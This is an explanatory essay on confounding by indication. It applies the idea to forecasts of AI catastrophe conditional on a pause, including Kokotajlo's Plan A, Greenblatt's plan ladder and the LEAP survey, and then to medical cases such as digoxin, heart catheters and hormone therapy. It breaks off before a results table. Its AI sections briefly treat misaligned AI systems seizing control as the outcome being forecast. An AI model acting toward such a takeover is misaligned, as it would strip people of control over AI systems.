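# Confounding by indication and the risk figures attached to AI pauses

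## What a pause-conditional risk figure says, and two ways to read it

Confounding by indication can distort any comparison of treated with untreated patients. The reason for giving a treatment is often a sign of a better or worse outlook, so the comparison mixes up the effect of the treatment with whatever led doctors to prescribe it. Epidemiologists have spent decades learning to detect this error and correct for it.

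People can make the same mistake with forecasts of AI risk. Some forecasters estimate the probability of AI catastrophe if a pause happens. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) by one company, by a government or under an international agreement. This pause-conditional risk figure describes the worlds in which a pause happens, and these may differ from other worlds in more than the pause. Those other differences need not concern someone who only wants to know what to expect, but they matter a great deal for deciding whether a pause is a good idea, and forecasters tend to offer the numbers to inform that decision.

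### Three forecasts and their conditions

In a late July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave "something like 15% chance of total catastrophe, conditional on doing Plan A". Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. Plan A is the group's proposal for a verified slowdown deal between the United States and China. The two governments would ban "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly automate the research that improves them, and publish nearly all training research. Each could destroy the other's newly built computing hardware if the deal collapsed. In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario for the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Development slows for most of the intervening decade, and work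 on more capable systems stops completely twice. The first halt lasts about six months in 2029, while the countries set up inspections, and a longer one follows in the 2030s, once AI matches top human experts.

Kokotajlo said that the scenario's authors put the chance of such a deal, Plan A "or something like it", anywhere from about 5% to 20%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consulting firm, gives a slightly lower range of 3% to 15%, taken from the scenario's written supplement.

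The 15% is also imprecise. Kokotajlo did not define "total catastrophe". He used the phrase while discussing concentration of power, so it may cover a permanent dictatorship as well as a takeover by AI systems, and he added that different people have different answers. Hamamoto reports that the individual authors put the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals nobody intended seize control, at 70% to 81% under Plan A. That leaves a takeover risk of 19% to 30%, which is higher than Kokotajlo's 15% for what sounds like a broader disaster. He may have had in mind a narrower event that not every takeover would amount to, or he may have been rounding from memory. He also compared the plan to Russian roulette, and one bullet in six chambers is a 17% chance, which is close to his 15%.

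Kokotajlo was vaguer about the world without a deal. He thinks it "more likely than not under current conditions" that AI systems will turn on people. In the supplement that Hamamoto summarizes, he gives only a 10% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover if companies race ahead at nearly full speed. Hamamoto also mentions a "70 percent" figure that Kokotajlo has cited in interviews, but does not say what it is the probability of. This problem is common with p(doom) figures, which are overall estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome from AI. According to the *List of p(doom) values* compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, people use the term for different events and often leave out the time horizon.

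An overall figure and a conditional one still have to fit together arithmetically. The overall risk is an average of the risk with a deal and the risk without one, each weighted by its chance:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | deal) × P(deal) + P(catastrophe | no deal) × P(no deal)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 70% and the 15% refer to the same event. If a deal has a 5% chance, the risk without one must be about 73%. If a deal has a 20% chance, it must be about 84%. In both cases the risk ratio, which is the risk with a deal divided by the risk without one, is about 0.2. This doesn't show that a deal would remove four fifths of the danger, because the ratio compares two sets of worlds without establishing whether the deal causes the difference between them.

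In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research and later a co-author of *AI 2040*, ranked five plans by how much political will each requires. Plan A, which requires the most, has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years of lead time, and in Plan C a leading company uses up its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D a small team inside a company works with limited computing power, and in Plan E hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His estimates for *AI 2040*, whose plans have the same letters but somewhat different definitions, give an idea of the risk under the plans in between. According to Hamamoto, they are about 20% for Plan C and 45% for Plan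 D.

Greenblatt's condition therefore combines extra time with political will. A world on the top rung has an extra decade, and it also has governments that cared enough to secure that decade and pay for extensive safety research during it. The rungs are ranked by will, and the time comes with it. So when the risk falls from 75% to 7% higher up, we can't tell from the ladder alone how much of the fall comes from the extra years and how much from the governments' commitment to safety.

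The third set of numbers comes from a survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly puts forecasting questions to AI experts, to superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) and to the public. For the wave of May 19 to June 10, 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, the panel asked how likely AI is to bring on a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered once for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and once for a world where it is rapid. In the slow world AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid world it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

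| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Risk ratio, slow to rapid | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Strictly speaking, these risk figures are conditional on slow AI progress up to 2030, not on a pause. The survey's condition covers slow progress from any cause, which could be a treaty, a technical obstacle, investors losing patience, or a war that cuts off the supply of chips. The scenario also fixes the pace of progress only up to 2030, so the 2% risk by 2100 includes seventy years in which AI may advance at any speed.

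The absolute levels in the three forecasts are not comparable, since a takeover, a tenth of humanity dying and an undefined "total catastrophe" are different events. But in all three, risk is several times lower where development is slower. People who favor a pause can point to that pattern, but its weight as evidence depends on how one reads the word "if".

### Learning of a pause and bringing one about

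On the evidential reading, a pause-conditional risk figure is the probability of catastrophe given that we learn a pause has happened, written P(catastrophe | pause). If Washington and Beijing signed a verified slowdown in 2029, for example, we would also learn that leaders were worried enough to negotiate and that the two governments were able to check each other's data centers. The figure takes all of this into account.

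On the interventional reading, the figure is the probability of catastrophe if somebody brought a pause about, whatever else is true of the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation for this, P(catastrophe | do(pause)). The do operator can be pictured as a change to a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some arrows run into the pause (from political will, say) and others run out of it (to the time available for safety research). Applying the operator means erasing every arrow into the pause, setting the pause to "yes", and leaving the rest of the diagram alone. Political will, the difficulty of the technical problem, and the state of US–China relations all stay as they were, and only the pause's effects change.

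Both readings are valid. Someone who wants to know how frightened to be on the morning after the headline should use the evidential figure, because everything they can infer from the headline is relevant. A president deciding whether to sign needs the interventional figure, because signing provides more time but doesn't change how hard the technical problem already was or how trustworthy the other side was.

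The two readings differ when there is a confounder, something that affects both whether the pause happens and how things turn out. Kokotajlo's remarks suggest two possible confounders. One is the difficulty of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. It affects the outcome directly, and it also affects how much pausing there is. Kokotajlo expects the length of any pause to depend on how alignment research is going, and he told 80,000 Hours that governments should pause longer if alignment looks bad. The other is the durability of agreements between the US and China, which affects both whether the two governments would make a deal and whether they would avoid racing later.

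Many other things affect the outcome without being confounders. For example, a pause produces extra years of safety research, which are much of the reason to want one. Correcting for them by comparing only worlds with equal amounts of research would therefore remove the benefit being measured. An election that happened to bring an advocate of pausing to power, and had no other bearing on AI, would not be a confounder either, because it would affect the outcome only through the pause.

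### The adjustment formula

To get from one reading to the other, sort the possible worlds by their confounders. Let z stand for one combination, such as "alignment is hard and the two governments distrust each other". The interventional risk is then:

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = Σ_z P(catastrophe | pause, z) × P(z)

In words: take each kind of world, ask how likely catastrophe is there given a pause, and average the answers, weighting each kind of world by how common it is overall. Statisticians call this the adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability looks almost the same:

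P(catastrophe | pause) = Σ_z P(catastrophe | pause, z) × P(z | pause)

The two sums contain the same risks and differ only in their weights. The interventional figure weights each kind of world by P(z), its share of all worlds, and the evidential figure weights it by P(z | pause), its share of the worlds in which a pause happens.

An invented example shows how much confounding by indication can change a risk figure. Suppose there are two kinds of world, harsh and mild, and they are equally common. In a harsh world, the chance of catastrophe is 60% without a pause and 30% with one. In a mild world, the chances are 20% and 10%. A pause halves the risk in both. By the adjustment formula, the risk under do(pause) is half of 30% plus half of 10%, which is 20%. The same method gives a 40% risk under do(no pause). These figures and the true risk ratio of 0.5 are the same in every row below. The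 rows differ only in which kind of world tends to pause.

| Chance of a pause: harsh worlds / mild worlds | Harsh share of the worlds that pause | Risk given that a pause happens | Risk given that none happens | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 30% / 10% | 75% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| 10% / 30% | 25% | 15% | 42.5% | 0.35 |

In every row, a pause has a 20% chance of happening overall and does the same good. The evidential figure rises to 25% when harsh worlds pause more often, which makes the pause look less useful than it is, and falls to 15% when mild worlds pause more often, which makes it look more useful than it is. A forecaster who reports 15% in the last row is correct, as long as everyone understands that the figure describes the worlds that pause. A policymaker who takes 15% as the risk that would follow from causing a pause will underestimate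 that risk by five percentage points, and will think the pause cuts risk by about two thirds when it cuts it by half.

It is hard to tell without data which row is closest to reality, because there are reasonable arguments both that dangerous worlds are more likely to pause and that well-run worlds are.

Bayes' theorem shows where the shift in weights comes from:

P(z | pause) = P(z) × P(pause | z) / P(pause)

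The evidential figure gives a kind of world more weight to the extent that it is likelier than average to pause. The ordinary conditional minus the adjustment formula therefore equals the covariance, across kinds of world, between the risk under a pause and the chance of a pause, divided by the overall chance of a pause. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) In the second row, the covariance is one percentage point, and dividing it by the overall chance of a pause, 0.2, gives the five-point gap between 25% and 20%.

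Dividing by the probability of a pause matters when a pause is rare, and a deal with a 5% to 20% chance is fairly rare. Suppose harsh worlds are five percentage points more likely to pause than mild ones. If a pause has a 20% chance overall, with harsh worlds pausing at 22.5% and mild ones at 17.5%, the evidential figure is off by 1.25 points. If it has a 5% chance overall, with rates of 7.5% and 2.5%, the figure is off by five points. So Kokotajlo's low odds for a deal make the choice of reading more important, because the less likely a pause is, the more unusual a world may have to be to have one.

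The formula works only if z includes all or nearly all of the confounders, because any that the forecaster leaves out still distort the weights. Every kind of world must also have some chance of pausing, or "the risk there given a pause" is undefined. Medical researchers can at least estimate the terms by counting patients. Forecasters have no paused and unpaused worlds to count, so for AI each term is a judgment, and the formula is useful because the forecaster has to state which judgments went into the total.

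Random assignment removes the need for a list of confounders. If a coin flip decides who receives a treatment, the chance of treatment is the same for every kind of patient. P(treatment | z) equals P(treatment), the fraction in Bayes' theorem becomes 1, and P(z | treatment) equals P(z). The two sets of weights are then the same, and so are the evidential and interventional figures, as in the first row of the table. This works even for confounders that nobody has measured or thought of, which is why medicine values randomized trials so highly. The groups are balanced only on average, so a small trial can still put more of the sicker patients in one group by chance, and the remedy is a larger trial.

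No one can randomize whether the world pauses. The nearest thing to an experiment in the interview is a set of about 100 tabletop war games run by Kokotajlo's group, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly ten of them, the organizers stipulated at the start that the US and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. This is a small-scale do operation, because the deal didn't depend on any player being alarmed or competent enough to bring it about. Those games went "much better on average", though a few still ended badly. This is the right kind of comparison, but the evidence is thin. Few games started with the deal, the organizers designed both the plan and the game, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the person playing the AI decides that it is misaligned.

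### Which reading the forecasters have in mind

None of the three forecasts comes with a label, so the intended reading has to be inferred from wording and use.

Kokotajlo's phrase can be read either way. "Conditional on" is the language of ordinary conditional probability, while "doing Plan A" sounds like an action. Elsewhere in the interview he leans toward the action. Asked which parts of the scenario are predictions, he said that, apart from the key recommendations, readers should by default take its contents as predictions of "what would happen if our main recommendations were implemented". He also used the 15% to argue about what governments should choose, conceding that the plan is dangerous but defending it as the least bad one. That argument needs the interventional reading. If the figure is low partly because only unusually sensible worlds reach such a deal, then the plan would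 reduce risk in the world as it is by less than the 15% suggests.

The written supplement is somewhat more explicit. According to Hamamoto, Eli Lifland, the co-author who wrote it, estimated outcomes on the assumption that each plan is attempted from early 2029. His median chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover is 72% for Plan A and 25% for the full-speed race, so the takeover risks are 28% and 75% and the risk ratio is about 0.37. Giving every plan the same starting date holds the world only partly fixed. If the US attempts Plan A in 2029, one can still imagine either today's government with a new policy or the sort of government that would attempt the plan, and the assumption as Hamamoto reports it doesn't specify which.

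The problem with Greenblatt's 7% goes beyond wording. Because political will defines the rungs, the figure resembles a single term of the adjustment formula, the risk given a long slowdown in worlds where political will is high, with no averaging over other worlds. One could reply that no other term exists, because a ten-year international slowdown without political will is a contradiction. That seems roughly right for his Plan A, but much less so for a pause of a few months that one company or government might impose for narrower reasons. The figure for the top rung should not be used to estimate what such a pause would do in a low-will world. Greenblatt's practical conclusion, that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, also relies on the differences between rungs, because it assumes that moving the world up a rung would lower the risk to that rung's figure.

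The LEAP report comes closest to addressing the issue. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". In statistics, to "identify" an effect is to isolate it from everything that merely accompanies it, so the institute is trying to estimate the effect of an intervention and concedes, with "partially", that it may not have fully isolated it. Optimists and pessimists among the respondents also gave a causal explanation, writing that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

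The survey's other numbers allow a rough check. If respondents had pictured the slow world as one where war or depression had slowed AI research, they should have given it a higher risk of non-AI catastrophes. For the rapid world, the median expert put the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, of which AI accounts for 10 points, leaving about 5. For the slow world, the AI risk is 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which implies a total near 7% and, again, about 5 points from other causes. This is weak evidence, because calculations that combine medians are imprecise, but it suggests that respondents changed the speed of AI and kept the rest of the world roughly the same, as the interventional reading requires.

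Forecasters' training may push them the other way. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That is a real credential, but contests reward people for predicting what actually happens. A pause-conditional risk figure can be scored only if a pause happens, and the forecaster who does best will then be the one who took into account the reasons for the pause. The same goes for conditional prediction markets, which cancel all bets unless the stated event occurs. A good forecaster who answers out of habit will therefore tend to give the evidential figure, even when the person asking wants to know what a pause would do.

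## How treating the sickest patients makes a treatment look harmful

A hospital that calculates the death rate among patients who took a drug gets an evidential figure, meaning the risk among the kind of people who are given that drug. If doctors reserve the drug for their sickest patients, the figure will be high even when the drug helps every one of them. This is the classic form of confounding by indication, where "indication" means the medical reason for prescribing a treatment.

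The idea comes from pharmacoepidemiology, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (Ajabnoor, 2026) defines as the study of how large numbers of people use drugs and what effects the drugs have. Researchers in the field work largely from medical records and insurance claims, so they study treatments that doctors chose, not ones assigned in an experiment. In 1983 the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen argued that this makes a drug's intended effects especially hard to measure. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure pills to prevent strokes, and they prescribe them most readily to people they expect to have one, so the people taking the pills tend to be at higher risk already. Side effects are usually easier to measure, since few doctors choose an antibiotic based on a patient's risk of a rash.

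*Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies* (Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues, 1999) illustrates the error with a dispute over calcium channel blockers, a class of blood-pressure drugs. Patients on these drugs had more heart attacks than patients on other blood-pressure drugs. Critics pointed out that doctors also prescribe them for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, and that angina is a major risk factor for heart attack. They argued that users would therefore have more heart attacks even if the drugs did nothing.

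### Severity, contraindication and channelling

Salas, Hofman and Stricker (1999), in *Confounding by indication*, wanted to keep that term separate from several related ones, including confounding by severity. In the strict sense, confounding by indication arises when the treated patients have a condition that the untreated ones lack, as with angina. Confounding by severity arises when everyone has the condition but the sicker patients get the drug. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of insulin, which doctors often start late in the course of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher, so insulin can seem to cause heart attacks. Most writers, including Hammad and colleagues, use "confounding by indication" for both, because in both the reason for prescribing is also a sign that the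 patient is more likely to do badly.

Confounding by contraindication works in the opposite direction. A contraindication is a reason to withhold a drug, and when doctors withhold a drug from frail patients, the patients who take it are healthier to begin with. The review *Beta-blocker use and COPD mortality* gives beta-blockers as the classic example. Doctors long hesitated to prescribe these heart drugs to people with COPD, a chronic lung disease, because they feared the drugs would worsen breathing. If the patients who did get them had healthier lungs, that may explain why some studies found that beta-blockers seemed to protect people with COPD.

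Doctors channel patients when they choose between similar drugs based on each patient's characteristics, which can confound comparisons of those drugs. Suppose one drug in a class has a reputation for damaging the kidneys. Doctors will steer patients with weak kidneys to a rival drug. As Hammad and colleagues point out, the rival will then have more kidney failure among its users, even though doctors chose it for its safety. Channelling distorts a comparison only if the trait that guides the choice also affects the outcome, as kidney function does here.

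### Two thousand patients

A hypothetical hospital has 2,000 patients with the same disease, 600 of them severely ill and 1,400 mildly. Without treatment, 40% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones die. Treatment halves both risks, to 20% and 5%. The doctors treat 480 of the severe patients but only 140 of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
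|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 480 | 96 (20%) | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| Mild | 140 | 7 (5%) | 1,260 | 126 (10%) |
| All patients | 620 | 103 (16.6%) | 1,380 | 174 (12.6%) |

In each row above the totals, treated patients die half as often as untreated patients. The totals make treatment appear to raise the risk of death by about a third (16.6% / 12.6% = 1.32) because 77% of the treated patients are severely ill, compared with 9% of the untreated.

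The adjustment formula corrects this by giving both groups the hospital's real mix of patients, 30% severe and 70% mild. If the doctors treated everyone, the risk would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, which is 9.5%. If they treated no one, it would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%, which is 19%. The risk ratio is 0.5, the same as within each severity group.

If an administrator trusted the bottom row and banned the treatment, deaths among the 2,000 patients would rise from 277 to 380.

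Real patients differ in dozens of ways, and sorting them by every combination of traits such as age, blood pressure and kidney function leaves most groups empty. Researchers therefore often use a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given recorded traits gets the treatment. In the invented hospital, the score is 80% for a severe patient and 10% for a mild one. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same score balances the traits used to estimate it. *The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases* (Alarkawi, Ali and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways to use the score, including weighting patients by it, sorting them into bands and matching them in pairs.

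Matching pairs treated patients with untreated patients of the same severity. Only 120 severe patients went untreated, so only 120 of the 480 treated severe patients can be matched, while all 140 treated mild patients can be. Among these 260 pairs, 31 treated and 62 untreated patients die, so the ratio is again the correct 0.5. But the other 360 treated severe patients are left out, which makes the matched group considerably healthier than the patients the doctors were treating. That doesn't matter here because the treatment works equally well for everyone. If its effect were different in the severely ill, the matched ratio would be correct for the pairs but wrong for the patients who usually get the drug.

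### Digoxin

Digoxin is a heart drug that strengthens the heartbeat and slows the pulse in atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. As better drugs came along, doctors increasingly reserved digoxin for patients who kept getting worse despite other treatment.

Ziff, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *Safety and efficacy of digoxin*, searched for every published comparison of patients on digoxin with patients on a placebo or no treatment. They found 52 studies, covering 621,845 patients, and pooled the death figures from 41 of them, grouping the analyses by how they handled differences between patients. The last column shows 95% confidence intervals, which indicate the uncertainty due to chance in each estimate.

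| Kind of comparison | Analyses | Patients | Risk ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 33 | 331,935 | 1.76 | 1.57–1.97 |
| Adjusted for recorded differences | 22 | 245,049 | 1.61 | 1.31–1.97 |
| Matched on propensity score | 13 | 414,604 | 1.18 | 1.09–1.26 |
| Randomized trials | 7 | 8,406 | 0.99 | 0.93–1.05 |

With no correction, digoxin seems to raise the risk of death by three quarters. In the randomized trials, it makes no difference to deaths. About four fifths of the trial patients came from one study, the DIG trial of 1997, in which 34.8% of patients on digoxin died and 35.1% of those on placebo (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, *Digoxin Revisited*, 2026). Fewer patients on digoxin went into hospital with worsening heart failure, 26.8% against 34.7% on placebo.

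The patients who took digoxin outside trials were sicker. Ziff and colleagues found that they were 2.4 years older on average and had about four times the odds of having heart failure. Their hearts pumped out 33% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat, against 42% for the other patients. Digoxin looked worse in studies where these gaps were wider. For each extra ten percentage points between the two groups in the use of diuretics, a sign of more serious heart failure, the risk ratio was about 19% higher. Cole and Francis (2015), in *Trials are best, ignore the rest*, describe the result as a "true but misleading association between death and digoxin". Patients on digoxin did die more often, but the association misled anyone deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

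The table somewhat overstates the correction, because each row pools different studies of different patients. All seven trials enrolled people with heart failure, while the unadjusted row also includes studies of other groups. The unadjusted ratio was 2.61 in those other groups and 1.33 in studies confined to heart failure or atrial fibrillation. That gap is roughly what one would expect if digoxin users differ from other patients by having a failing heart in a mixed population, but only by being sicker where everyone has heart disease. For patients with heart failure or atrial fibrillation, the fairer sequence is therefore 1.33 unadjusted, 1.18 matched and 0.99 randomized. The ratio still falls, but by less than half as much as in the table.

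After matching, digoxin still appeared to increase deaths by 18%. The most likely explanation is residual confounding, the confounding that remains after researchers have corrected for everything in their records. Ziff and colleagues note that doctors often prescribe digoxin when they see a patient deteriorating despite other drugs. A database may record that a patient has heart failure and takes a diuretic, but it is less likely to record that she was more breathless than the week before, which may be why her doctor prescribed digoxin.

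Suppose the invented hospital's charts list 300 of the 600 severe patients as mild. The doctors can still see who is severely ill, and they treat 80% of those patients as before. Among the patients listed as severe, a researcher who has only the charts correctly finds that 20% die with treatment and 40% without. But the 1,700 patients listed as mild are now a mixture, and among them 55 of 380 treated patients die (14.5%), against 150 of 1,320 untreated patients (11.4%). Adjusting for severity as the charts record it gives a risk of death of 15.3% with treatment and 15.7% without, a ratio of 0.98. Although the researcher has adjusted for the correct variable with the correct formula, a treatment that halves deaths appears to have almost no effect.

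Another difficulty is a lack of overlap between treated and untreated patients. When almost all very sick patients take a drug and almost no healthy ones do, the estimate of how sick patients would have fared without it depends on the statistical model. Ziff and colleagues cite three analyses of the same dataset, from the AFFIRM trial in atrial fibrillation, that reached different conclusions about whether digoxin was safe.

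Critics can also invoke residual confounding too freely, since it can explain away any result they dislike. Psaty and colleagues calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain their own result, which after adjustment put the risk of a heart attack 1.57 times as high on calcium channel blockers as on beta-blockers. To reduce that ratio to 1, a factor present in 20% of patients would have to multiply the odds of a heart attack by about five and the odds of getting the drug by about four. A much weaker factor could explain digoxin's 1.18. By the same calculations, a factor in 20% of patients that multiplied both odds by 2.5 would cut 1.57 to 1.33, a reduction by a factor of 1.18. An unrecorded difference of that size is easy to believe, given how much digoxin patients differed on the factors researchers did record.

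Some researchers still think the harm is real. A meta-analysis of atrial fibrillation patients, *Digoxin Use and Adverse Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, concludes that the link between digoxin and death is valid because the results were consistent across study types. *The impact of serum concentration‐guided digoxin therapy on mortality* cites a pooled analysis of more than 825,000 patients that also found more deaths. Neither argument does much to rule out confounding. If doctors everywhere tend to give digoxin to sicker patients, studies will agree, and a larger sample will reduce chance error without removing the bias.

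In 2015 there were no trials of digoxin's effect on deaths in people who had atrial fibrillation without heart failure. Newer trials have narrowed this gap a little. Saad and colleagues report a trial of 1,769 Indian patients with rheumatic heart disease, about 70% of whom had atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm disorder. Death or new or worsening heart failure was less common on digoxin (31.4% against 35.5%), and the benefit was greater in those with atrial fibrillation. They also cite a pooled analysis of three heart failure trials, two of them recent, in which deaths were again about equal with and without digoxin or the related drug digitoxin.

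Digoxin is probably an extreme case. Ziff and colleagues think it is more prone to this bias than other treatments. Alarkawi and colleagues cite comparisons across a range of conditions in which well-designed observational studies and trials gave similar estimates.

### A tube in the heart

Doctors use right heart catheterization to monitor very ill patients. They thread a thin tube through a vein and the right side of the heart into the artery that leads to the lungs, where it measures pressure and blood flow. They are most likely to want those measurements when a patient's circulation is failing.

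In 1987, a study by Gore and colleagues found higher mortality among heart attack patients who had the catheter. According to the review *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques*, the study did not adjust for how ill the patients were, but it prompted an editorial calling for a moratorium on the catheter.

Connors and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization*, took much more care. They followed 5,735 critically ill adults in five American teaching hospitals, of whom 2,184 had the catheter, and matched patients on a propensity score for having it in the first 24 hours of intensive care. A panel of four intensive-care doctors and three cardiologists chose the variables for the score, according to *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome*, a statistical tutorial that reuses their data. The catheter still looked dangerous,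 with mortality at 30 days 24% higher among patients who had it, according to a news report of the time, *Safety of heart catheterization questioned for ICU patients* (1996).

*Characteristics of pulmonary artery catheter use in multicenter ICUs in Japan* recounts that none of the randomized trials that followed in the 2000s showed that the catheter improved survival. Taken together, the trials did not confirm the extra deaths either. By 2013 doctors were using the catheter about two thirds less than in 1999. The 1996 result most likely arose because doctors at the bedside noticed signs of danger that the seven specialists had not included as variables.

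*High Resolution Treatment Effects Estimation* reanalyzed the same patients with 55 variables and a more sophisticated machine-learning method. Its survival results matched the earlier ones, so the treatment still looked harmful. The method assumes that no confounder is missing from the data, but the patients' records cannot show whether that is true.

The catheter is a less clear example than digoxin. The trials left out some groups, including patients recovering from open-heart surgery. Doctors also tend to enroll patients when they are unsure whether to use the catheter, so it may have affected the 1996 patients differently from those in the trials. And not all observational studies find harm. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anesthesiology, describes a Korean study of 61,405 heart surgery patients in which the odds of dying within a year were 19% lower with the catheter.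 The catheter may help these patients, or Korean surgeons may have had different reasons for choosing it.

Specialists know the problem well. Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras (2019), in *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, reviewed 117 articles from 2000 to 2018 whose main purpose was to point out some bias in drug studies based on medical or insurance records. Confounding of some kind came up in 74 (63%), and confounding by indication in 38 (32%), more than any other specific type of bias. These are shares of articles about bias, so they measure how much the problem worries methodologists, not how many drug studies have it.

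### When the treatment really is harmful

A reader who knows about digoxin can be too quick to dismiss evidence that a treatment is harmful. In the 1990s Hayes and colleagues randomly divided 100 intensive-care patients into two equal groups. Doctors gave one group standard care and tried to raise the other's blood flow and oxygen supply above normal levels. *The Evolving Concepts of Haemodynamic Support* reports that 54% of the aggressively treated patients died, against 34% of the others. The trial was small, but its doctors could not have reserved the aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, because it was assigned at random. If the same death rates had come from ordinary hospital records, a reader who knew about confounding by indication might well have dismissed them.

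The raw figures can't show which of the two explanations is right. Suppose a second hospital also has 2,000 patients, but its doctors draw lots to decide whom to treat, and the treatment is mildly poisonous, raising the risk of death from 12.6% to 16.6%. Its records show 103 deaths among 620 treated patients and 174 among 1,380 untreated ones, the same four numbers as in the first hospital. Banning the treatment would lead to 103 more deaths in the first hospital and about 25 fewer in the second.

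To tell the hospitals apart, a researcher needs to know why the doctors treated the patients they did. For some drugs, those reasons have little to do with the patient's risk of the side effect. Psaty and colleagues cite the blood clots in women on early contraceptive pills. Doctors prescribed the pill to prevent pregnancy, and neither they nor the women expected clots, so a tendency to clot had little chance to influence who took it. Confounding by indication is therefore a weak explanation for the clots, which were a real side effect.

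When a drug has several uses, researchers can also check whether the risk appears regardless of why patients take it. People who take acid-suppressing drugs get more cancer of the esophagus, but many of them take the drugs for acid reflux, which can itself lead to that cancer. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* notes that the association held across the different reasons for taking the drugs, which suggests that it is genuine. Some doubt remains because an undiagnosed tumor can cause the indigestion that leads someone to take the drugs, a problem known as protopathic bias.

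Even good evidence sometimes leaves it unclear whether a drug or the illness it treats caused the harm. In 1989 Crane and colleagues linked fenoterol, an inhaled asthma drug, to asthma deaths in New Zealand. The obvious defense was that people with the worst asthma used it most. A later study compared fenoterol with albuterol, a similar inhaler that doctors prescribed for the same reasons, and found that deaths rose with the dose of both. This could mean that heavy use of any such inhaler is a marker of badly controlled asthma, as many doctors concluded, or that both drugs are dangerous in large amounts. *Lesson 4* (2022), from a University of North Carolina course in pharmacoepidemiology, answers the question of whether the fenoterol deaths were a case of confounding by indication with "Maybe, but not entirely!"

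## Why hormone therapy looked protective until it was tested

Unlike digoxin, which looked more dangerous than it was, hormone therapy for menopause looked better than it was. In dozens of studies, women who took hormones had much less heart disease than women who didn't, and doctors began prescribing hormones partly to protect the heart. When researchers later assigned the treatment at random, they found no such protection.

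After menopause a woman's ovaries produce much less estrogen, and hormone therapy replaces some of it. Women who have had a hysterectomy can take estrogen alone. Other women also take a progestin, which acts like the hormone progesterone, because estrogen alone can cause cancer in the lining of the uterus. Cagnacci and Venier (2019), in *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy*, recount that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first approved the treatment only for hot flashes, and added preventing osteoporosis in 1988. The American College of Physicians went further and issued guidelines for using hormones to prevent chronic diseases. By the 1990s more than one in four American women were taking them, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025).

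Most of the evidence for heart protection came from cohort studies, which follow a large group of people for years without assigning them any treatment. One was the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976 with 121,700 American nurses aged 30 to 55. Every two years the nurses filled in a questionnaire about their illnesses, risk factors and hormone use. Palacios (2008), in *Advances in hormone replacement therapy*, cites a summary of more than 40 observational studies in which current and past users had 40–50% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken hormones. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 pooled analysis that found a risk ratio of 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for the combined treatment. The 95% confidence interval for estrogen alone was 0.65 to 0.75, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

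### Two trials with different results

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested the claim in two trials, which enrolled 27,347 women aged 50 to 79 between 1993 and 1998. In one, 16,608 women who still had a uterus took either estrogen plus a progestin or a placebo. In the other, 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy took either estrogen alone or a placebo. The investigators stopped the combined trial in July 2002, after a median of 5.6 years, because breast cancers had increased and the risks outweighed the benefits. They stopped the estrogen trial in February 2004, after a median of 7.2 years, because estrogen was causing strokes without preventing heart disease.

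The table gives the results up to those dates, as reported in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Health Outcomes* (Manson, Chlebowski and colleagues, 2013). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and here it can be read like a risk ratio. The extra cases are per 10,000 women per year, and a minus sign means fewer cases on hormones.

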